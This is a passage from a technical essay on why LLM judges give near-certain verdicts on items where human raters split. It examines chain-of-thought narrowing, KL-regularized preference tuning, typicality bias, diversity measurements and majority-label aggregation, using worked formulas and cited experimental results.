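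Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that two different distributions can have the same discrete score but different means. The example above shows that different distributions can also have the same mean. In their experiments, probability-weighted scores on a 100-point scale contradicted the same judge's direct comparisons less often than ordinary scores did (14.9 percent instead of 23.3 percent for Llama-3.1-70B). But their formula, as printed, applies the softmax to probabilities instead of logits. If a judge were certain of one of five possible scores, the formula would give that score a probability of only 0.40 and each of the others 0.15. This mostly preserves the ranking of responses, but it makes a confident judge look divided.

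In an appendix, Wang, Zhang and Choi compare the judge's whole distribution with the human one. On the 961 comparisons with several raters, GPT-4o's probabilities were more spread out when people disagreed, but the rank correlations were weak, at 0.19 to 0.27. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was similarly weak when the judge gave scores, and absent when it named the better response. The researchers also used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. There GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but was close to zero for complexity and verbosity.

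They then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the judge was from the raters. This distance multiplies the share of probability that must move by how far it must move along the scale (here from 0 to 1). The table compares putting all the probability on the judge's most likely answer with using its full distribution. The judge wrote no explanation in either case.

| Human judgments | Judge | Distance using mode | Distance using full distribution |
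|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, better response | GPT-4o | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| MT-Bench, better response | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | GPT-4o | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.259 | 0.219 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | GPT-4o | 0.186 | 0.179 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.182 | 0.164 |

On helpfulness, using the full distribution reduced the distance by about 15 percent. On MT-Bench, it helped GPT-4o a little and made Llama-3.1-8B worse. In a further test on HelpSteer2's pairwise preferences, the order of the responses strongly biased both judges, and their spread did not correlate with human disagreement.

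Some of the remaining distance comes from the small number of raters. The MT-Bench comparisons with several raters had 2.6 on average. If only two people voted on the running item, a judge that gave the exact 60-to-40 split would still be at an average distance of 0.29 from their votes, compared with 0.40 for a judge that always answered A. These results therefore can't show that the judge's probabilities are badly wrong, but they give little support to the idea that the human shares can be read from them.

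The shape of the distributions is another reason for doubt. If a response divides people into two camps, the judge's scores should have two peaks. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much probability must be added to leave a single peak, as a share of the new total. For the split of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 above, the result is 0.20. GPT-4o averaged 0.012 on MT-Bench when it used the nine-point scale and gave no written explanation. Many of these responses may not have divided people, so a low average is not surprising. A 99-point scale produced many peaks, mainly because the model assigns more probability to round numbers. With a written explanation, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each neighboring number.

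### Reasoning before the verdict

Evaluators often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The final probabilities then depend on the explanation the model has just written. *G-VEval* (2024), a paper on scoring image and video captions, gives the overall probability of score $i$ as an average over all the reasons $R_j$ that the model might have written:

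$$p(i) = \sum_j p(i \mid R_j)\, p(R_j).$$

An ordinary run produces only one explanation, so the evaluator sees $p(i \mid R_j)$ for that explanation and not $p(i)$.

Suppose 60 percent of a judge's possible explanations of the running item favor A, and each leads to A with a probability of 0.98. The other 40 percent favor B and lead to B with the same probability. The overall probability of A is $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.596$, almost exactly the human share. But after any one explanation, the judge appears 98 percent certain of either A or B. If the software also generates the explanation greedily, the judge gives the same verdict every time.

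The variance of the score $S$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R]).$$

The first part is the average spread that remains after an explanation, and the second is the variation from one explanation to another. A single run can't reveal the second part, which makes up 92 percent of the variance in this example. *G-VEval* justifies using one explanation by reporting that the second part was close to zero in its experiments. That assumption may be reasonable for captions, but it is risky for items with good arguments on both sides.

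Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much the explanation narrows the judge distribution. The table gives the distribution's average standard deviation, with every scale converted to 0–1.

| Judge and format | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one response at a time | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
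| GPT-4o, naming the better | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one response at a time | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

GPT-4o's spread of 0.103 is about 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 9, and an explanation reduces it to about 0.3 of a point. The spread was narrower with an explanation in every case measured. For comparison, a 60-to-40 choice between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.49. Most of the pairs were probably less contested than that, so the averages alone don't prove that GPT-4o is overconfident. But when GPT-4o named the better response after an explanation, there was almost no spread left for an evaluator to read.

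The narrowing often made the judges less accurate too. When judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But smaller models were less accurate at picking the better response without an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, fell from 74.2 to 68.6 percent, even when the researchers used the mean.

Other studies found clearer benefits from reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen 3 models averaged 84.5 percent on a multilingual version of RewardBench when they reasoned first and 75.6 percent when they did not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were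 stable or improved slightly. If an item has a right answer, reaching it through an explanation should make the judge more certain. On the running item, the same certainty leaves out the 40 people who chose B, and a benchmark with one correct answer per item can't measure that loss.

Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one reasoning prompt for each format, generated each explanation with greedy decoding and did not combine several explanations. Their results therefore show that a single run gives a narrow range of verdicts, but a judge that wrote many different explanations might still reach both.

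### What the probabilities should show

If the read-out is the main cause of verdict collapse, an evaluator should be able to recover the human shares by reading the judge's full distribution over verdicts before it settles on one line of reasoning. The probabilities would be near 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B on the running item, closer together on a 55-to-45 item, and much further apart on a 90-to-10 item. A probability of 0.99 for A on all three would count against this explanation.

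## How preference tuning concentrates a model's answers

When a judge puts nearly all its probability on one answer to a question that splits people 60 to 40, preference tuning is a plausible cause. The usual training objective can produce this near-certainty even if the raters are careful and the training works perfectly.

### From votes to rewards

The standard form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe its three steps. Developers first train a pretrained model on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare pairs of the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict their choices. Finally, the language model learns to write responses that score higher.

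Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the share of people who prefer A depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A 90-to-10 split gives a gap of 2.20, and an even split gives a gap of zero. The size of the gap in the reward model therefore still reflects how divided the raters were. Such divisions are common in preference data. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent from two earlier projects with trained labelers.

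Training on the reward alone would lead the model to answer A every time, because any mixture of A and B earns a lower average reward than A by itself. Xiao and colleagues point out that this is true even when the majority for A is only 51 to 49.

### The penalty for moving away

Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the tuned model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability under the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximizes

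$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the same divergence that appears in the Jensen-Shannon distance.

To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting it into the objective, the reference terms cancel:

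$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\ln Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So the best possible tuned model is exactly $\pi^*$. For two answers, its odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

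where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of raters who prefer each answer.

The table shows the tuned model's probability of A for different human splits and penalties when the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities.

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
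| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the raters' shares. At $\beta = 0.1$, it turns a 60-to-40 split into 98.3 to 1.7. Dividing the reward gap by $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing the logits by a low sampling temperature, except that training builds the result into the model's weights.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that solving the training problem correctly naturally reduces variety. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. But only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, and reward scales differ between projects. A value of 0.001 that is common for rewards between 0 and 1 has a different effect on rewards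 from a Bradley-Terry model, so knowing $\beta$ alone isn't enough to judge how much training has sharpened a model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It correctly proves that the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, but that probability can be tiny. On the running item, B's probability at the optimum is 1.7 percent at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ at $\beta = 0.01$.

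The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' shares correctly, that the language model can represent any distribution, and that training reaches the optimum. If developers stop training early, the model will not fully reach $\pi^*$.

Applying the formula to judges requires a further, more important assumption, that the tuning data rewarded verdicts. In the formula, A and B are responses that the model writes, whereas a judge reads two finished answers and writes a verdict about them. The data would have rewarded verdicts if, for example, raters compared the responses "A is better" and "B is better" and chose the one that matched their own view. If the data contained only recipes and emails, any narrowing of the verdicts would have to carry over from those tasks.

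### When the reference model already leans one way

The raters' shares survive at $\beta = 1$ only because the example gave A and B equal probabilities before tuning. Xiao and colleagues show that any other starting point distorts the result, even with a perfect reward model. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's probability of A is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_A}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_A + \pi_{\text{ref}}(B)\,p_B}.$$

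Here is what happens to the running item, with its 60-to-40 split, from four starting points:

| Reference model (A, B) | Tuned model's probability of A, $\beta = 1$ | Tuned model's probability of A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 60% | 98.3% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 69% | 98.9% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 93% | 99.8% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 27% | 93.5% |

In the second row, pretraining has already taught the model the human shares, so tuning on the same people's votes counts their preference twice and moves a correct 60 percent to 69. The last row shows how a judge might favor the minority's answer. With a strong penalty, the reference model's lean toward B outweighs the raters' preference for A. Under the condition GX-Chen and colleagues give, the two balance at $\beta = \ln(0.6/0.4)/\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 0.29$, where the tuned model is evenly split although neither the raters nor the reference model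 were. With a weaker penalty than that, the tuned model favors A.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives nearly all the probability to one response, and the tuned model's answers don't reflect the minority's preference. To see how often this might occur, they generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated each response's share of the pair's total probability. The shares were very often close to 0 or 1 for the reference models but much more even for the reward models.

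They also measured the KL divergence from the tuned model's shares to the reward model's, which averaged 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B after standard RLHF. These are large values. If the reward model gives A a share of 0.6, a tuned model that always wrote A would have a divergence of only $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. A model that always wrote the same response would reach 2.23 only if the reward model gave that response a share of 0.11. In many pairs, the tuned models must therefore have strongly favored the response that the reward model scored lower, so they did more than exaggerate the majority's preference.

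The likely reason, which Xiao and colleagues suggest, is that the responses differ in length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely, whatever its quality. This doesn't apply to a judge that answers with a single token, A or B. A reference model could still lean heavily toward one verdict for another reason, such as favoring the answer that comes first, but the lopsided shares in this experiment are not evidence that it does.

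### Choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested very short answers, which are closer to what a judge produces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random with equal probability. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary training at several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer. In most of them it was 1, which was more likely before training.

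The formula doesn't predict this. If two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps their odds the same as in the reference model, for any $\beta$. A model that started with twice as many 1s as 2s should still have had twice as many after tuning. The runs concentrated the answers more than the optimum would, unless the starting odds were already extreme.

One plausible explanation is that the KL penalty was too weak to preserve the mixture. If the reference model is evenly split, moving to a single answer adds $\beta\ln 2$ to the penalty, which is 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$, compared with a reward of 1. While the model still makes formatting mistakes, each correct answer also makes that answer more likely in future, and the model produces more 1s from the beginning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to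 collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

The model could have learned to give both answers. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward for the less likely correct answer, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. So reinforcement learning can remove one of two acceptable one-token answers even though nobody prefers the other. This is stronger evidence for verdict collapse than results on long texts. However, the model was picking a number, not evaluating anything, and a program computed the reward without human votes.

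### A preference for the familiar

So far, the raters' votes have been taken as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look at why people vote as they do. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that this typicality bias concentrates a model on its most conventional responses. They measure how typical a response is by its probability under a pretrained model, which serves as the reference, and write the reward as

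$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The noise cancels when one compares responses to the same prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

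Tuning therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally useful and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\gamma = 5$, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, and the tuned model answers A about 88 percent of the time and B about 12 percent.

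The raters' votes already include any preference for familiar text, so typicality bias explains where the reward gap comes from rather than adding to it. If it were the only reason for the 60-to-40 vote in this example, $\alpha$ would be 1, and a $\gamma$ of 5 would correspond to $\beta = 0.25$. The earlier formula gives the same result, since multiplying the starting odds of 1.5 by $1.5^{1/0.25}$ also gives $1.5^5$. Typicality bias also offers a reason why votes might often favor the answer the model already leans toward, so that tuning reinforces the lean.

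To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

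People clearly favored the more probable text, but this needn't be a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear response may be both more probable and more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates of $\alpha$ use log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means an average, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 for a 200-token response corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the power would be 1.03 instead of 6.7. The two measures are the same for a one-token verdict, but HelpSteer contains ratings of full responses, so it doesn't provide an estimate of $\alpha$ for verdicts.

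### Models before and after tuning

If preference tuning is responsible, a model's answers should become less varied at that stage of training. Zhang and colleagues checked this with Tulu 3, a family of models whose intermediate versions are available. They had each version continue poems and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the poems' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

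| Version of Tulu 3 (70B) | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After preference tuning | 10.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more than half of the diversity, and preference tuning then removed roughly half of what remained. In absolute terms, supervised fine-tuning removed over twice as much. The preference tuning used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model but aims for the same optimum as methods that use one.

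Other models lose diversity at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, all the answers given after alignment had the same meaning. The paper treats this as proof that the narrowing comes from the model's learned distribution rather than from decoding. That may be right, but many of these questions have a correct answer, and a model loses nothing of value by always giving it.

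*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews other studies of how tuning affects diversity. In a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. An older study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less diverse but made no meaningful difference to the diversity of responses to general instructions.

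Whether diversity appears to fall also depends on how it is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with two common reinforcement learning methods. Diversity in meaning, again based on embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of word sequences rose. The average number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, with standard errors of about 0.25. For contested questions, the number of distinct answers is the most relevant measure, because a judge can find new ways to explain the same verdict.

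Survey questions resemble verdicts more closely than poems do, because people choose from a short list of answers. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 percent. Skobelev and colleagues provide newer results, from four small models that had already been tuned to follow instructions. They compared the models' answers with those in three large surveys of public opinion, using the probability that two independent answers to a question are the same:

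$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

$C(p)$ is 0.52 for the raters of the running item and 1 for the always-A judge, so the ratio of the judge's value to the raters' is $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people. For three of the four models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9.

This is good evidence that tuned models can be much narrower than people on questions with fixed answers. It doesn't show which stage of training narrowed them, because the study compared the models with people and not with their pretrained versions. The ratio also doesn't measure which answer the model gives the most probability. A judge that gave 60 percent of its probability to B would have a perfect ratio of 1.

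### How much similarity is too much?

The best-known evidence of narrow output comes from the text-generation experiments in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

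In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute what these numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues had reported a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired responses, mostly to different requests. But two mottos for the same page will resemble each other more than a motto resembles a recipe, even if the mottos express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. One version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

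Some of the effect remains after this comparison. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed a strong concentration in the paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. In their sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. In 2,150 of the original responses, the figure was 90.2 percent. They dispute the claim that the responses formed two clusters, rivers and weavers, because only 3.3 percent of those original responses mentioned weaving and the rest used many other comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

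Neither study collected metaphors from people. If 80 percent of people would also choose a river, the models' answers would fairly reflect human ones. The studies also didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so the similarity could come from the pretraining data.

The most important evidence on whether tuning removes the spread of answers from a model's weights comes from changing the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a sampling method that adjusts the range of possible tokens to the model's confidence, 61.2 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. In the Tulu 3 experiment, diversity stayed at around 30 percent after tuning when the prompt asked for several poems along with their probabilities. A tuned model may therefore still contain alternatives that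 it almost never gives in response to an ordinary request. If so, near-certain verdicts would show how tuning has changed the answers to one prompt, not that the model has lost all information about the other side.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues also challenge the idea that fine-tuning always makes models too narrow. They studied supervised fine-tuning on examples of human answers, and split the expected ratio between the model's and people's chance of agreement into parts. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ is the distribution of one trained model and $b$ is the average difference between them over many training runs, then

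$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}\right] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i\right].$$

The first two terms in the brackets can't be negative, so they can only increase narrowness. Suppose half of the training runs on the running item end at $(0.8, 0.2)$ and half at $(0.4, 0.6)$. Their average is $(0.6, 0.4)$, the same as the population's split, but two answers from the same run match 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 52 percent for two people. Random differences between runs therefore make models narrower on average than the population, even without bias.

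The last term can have either sign. If every run ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $b = (-0.1, 0.1)$, the squared differences add 0.02, and the last term subtracts 0.04. The ratio is 0.96, so the model varies slightly too much. Skobelev and colleagues observed errors in both directions in small models trained on artificial languages, where the correct probabilities were known. They also compared the structure of programs written by the four instruction-tuned models with that of human solutions. Before the study's own fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models already wrote more varied programs than people did.

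The study also proves that the gap in the chance of agreement can't exceed the square root of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. As a model gets closer to the human distribution, its diversity must therefore approach the human level. Whether training brings the model closer depends on the training target. The target is $p$ for supervised fine-tuning on many people's answers, but $\pi^*$ for preference tuning, which for the running item can be $(0.983, 0.017)$. More preference data and better optimization would then bring the model closer to the wrong distribution. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of preference tuning persist as the amount of preference data grows. Their results rule out the claim that fine-tuning always reduces a model's diversity, but don't refute the KL argument.

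### What a direct test on judges would need

Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from poems, metaphors and chat responses, so extending it to verdicts is an inference. A direct test would have the pretrained, supervised fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of the same model judge the same contested items. Each item would need many human votes, and the items should range from even splits to near-unanimity. With 100 raters per item, the standard error of a 60 percent share is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a 60-to-40 item from a 90-to-10 one.

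The researchers would record the probabilities of the verdict tokens before the model writes any explanation, because the explanation itself narrows them, and average over both orders of the answers. Pretrained models often don't follow instructions, so all versions should get the same prompt with a few solved examples. The researchers should also check how much probability goes to tokens other than A and B.

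The formula for the optimum makes a precise prediction for such a test. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

The shift from the reference model to the tuned one should therefore grow with the human majority. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would be zero for an evenly split item, 2.0 for a 55-to-45 item, 4.1 for a 60-to-40 item and 22 for a 90-to-10 item. If a tuned judge also became nearly certain on even splits, the exaggeration of small majorities could not explain this, and something like the drift in the experiment with 1s and 2s would be a more likely cause. If the pretrained model already gave A a probability of 0.99 on 60-to-40 items, preference tuning would not have caused the collapse.

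To establish cause, the researchers could tune several copies of one model on the same comparisons with different values of $\beta$. Lower values should produce more concentrated verdicts on items outside the training data. Tuning other copies on comparisons without judging tasks would show whether concentration carries over from ordinary responses to verdicts.

They would also have to keep every rater's vote on the training comparisons. If they kept only the majority's choice, the reward model could learn a gap far larger than 0.41, and tuning could then produce a judge that gives the same answer almost every time, even at $\beta = 1$.

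## Majority labels in training and testing

When several people have compared the same two responses, developers usually train the reward model only on the majority vote, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators often also keep only the majority label when they test judges. If these practices are the cause of verdict collapse, judges give one answer to a contested item because developers train them on data with one answer per item and then keep the judges that reproduce that answer most often.

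### What the training loss rewards

A hard label records one answer per item, which is A for the running item. A soft label records the raters' shares, 0.6 and 0.4. If a model gives A the probability $q$, its cross-entropy loss on the majority label is $-\ln q$. Its loss on the soft label is the same as in the pretraining example and is lowest at $q = 0.6$.

| Predicted probability of A | Loss on the majority label | Loss on the soft label |
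|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The loss on the majority label keeps falling as $q$, the probability the model gives that label, approaches 1. A model that already predicts the share of people who chose each label can therefore still lower its loss by becoming more certain of the majority label.

Developers don't need soft labels to keep the minimum at 0.6. They can also keep the 100 votes as 100 separate training examples, 60 labeled A and 40 labeled B. Training changes the gap between the two logits in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is $q-1$ for each A vote and $q$ for each B vote. The total is

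$$60(q-1) + 40q = 100(q-0.6),$$

which is zero at $q = 0.6$. Each of these votes is as discrete as the majority label, so the damage comes from aggregating the votes and not from using discrete labels.

This argument assumes that the model can fit each item's label, but on new items it has to rely on what similar training items had in common. Suppose a training set contains thousands of pairs in which 60 percent of people prefer the longer answer, and the model can't distinguish one pair from another. Its best prediction is then the share of pairs whose label favors the longer answer, which depends on how many people voted on each pair.

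| Raters per pair | Label is the majority vote | Developers keep only unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | 68% | 88% |
| 99 | 98% | over 99.99% |

With three to five raters, which is typical of preference data, majority voting raises the best prediction only from 60 percent to between 65 and 68 percent. Memorization of individual labels or some other cause would have to account for the rest of the rise to near-certainty. Discarding contested pairs has a larger effect than voting on them. Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, so a model trained on it would have few examples from which to learn that people disagree.

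### Five labels and a hundred

Majority labels from a few raters are also often wrong about what most people think. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured how often this happens by collecting new labels for items from existing datasets. Kohli later used the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, to compare nine judges with human raters.

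Two of these datasets were SNLI and MNLI. For SNLI, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes, people read an image's caption and wrote three hypotheses about the image: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. MNLI used the same labels for a wider range of speech and writing. Five people labeled each item in the development sets, and researchers treated the majority label as correct.

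Nie and colleagues selected SNLI and MNLI items with low agreement, where only three of the five labels matched, and collected 100 new labels for each. The majority label changed on 25 percent of the 1,514 SNLI items and 32 percent of the 1,599 MNLI items. These changes amount to 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each, although nobody relabeled the remaining items. Nie and colleagues also relabeled all 1,532 items in the development set of αNLI, where people choose which of two hypotheses better explains how one event led to another. The new majority differed from the single original label on 11 percent of them.

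The high rates on the selected items don't require anyone to have changed their mind. Suppose there are only two options and a share $p$ of the population prefers the more popular one. Given that five raters split three to two, the chance that their majority is on the wrong side is

$$\frac{p^2(1-p)^3}{p^3(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p)^3} = 1-p.$$

For the running item, a three-to-two vote would favor B 40 percent of the time. A model trained on the B label would learn to be certain of the minority's answer. Change rates of 25 to 32 percent are consistent with true majorities that average about 70 to 75 percent.

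Five labels also can't show whether a close vote reflects real division. Two SNLI items each had three original votes for "entailment" and two for "neutral", but 100 new labels for each gave very different results. In the first, the caption describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new labels split 50 to 50. In the second, the caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Of the new labels, 93 were "neutral", a clear majority against the original label.

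Nie and colleagues then compared the human shares with the softmax probabilities of several language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa. The models could not recover the human distribution, and they were nearly perfect on items with high agreement but barely better than guessing on items with low agreement. None of them had gone through preference tuning, so a model can miss the human distribution without that step. They had learned from datasets with one label per example, but the comparison doesn't show that these labels caused the failure, since the models might also have lacked the ability to recognize contested items. ChaosNLI remains a common test of this ability, and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it.

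### Reward models and divided votes

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of aggregation more directly by training reward models both on majority labels and on every individual vote. They used MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 response pairs, and the full version of HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators for each of about 12,000. Annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

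The reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to its preferred response on 500 examples left out of training.

| Training data | Pairs with an agreed winner | Pairs with an agreed tie |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MultiPref, all votes | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
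| HelpSteer2, all votes | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Majority labels made the reward models more decisive, as the loss argument predicts, but the effect was modest and no average came near 0.99. This is consistent with the small effect of voting among three to five people.

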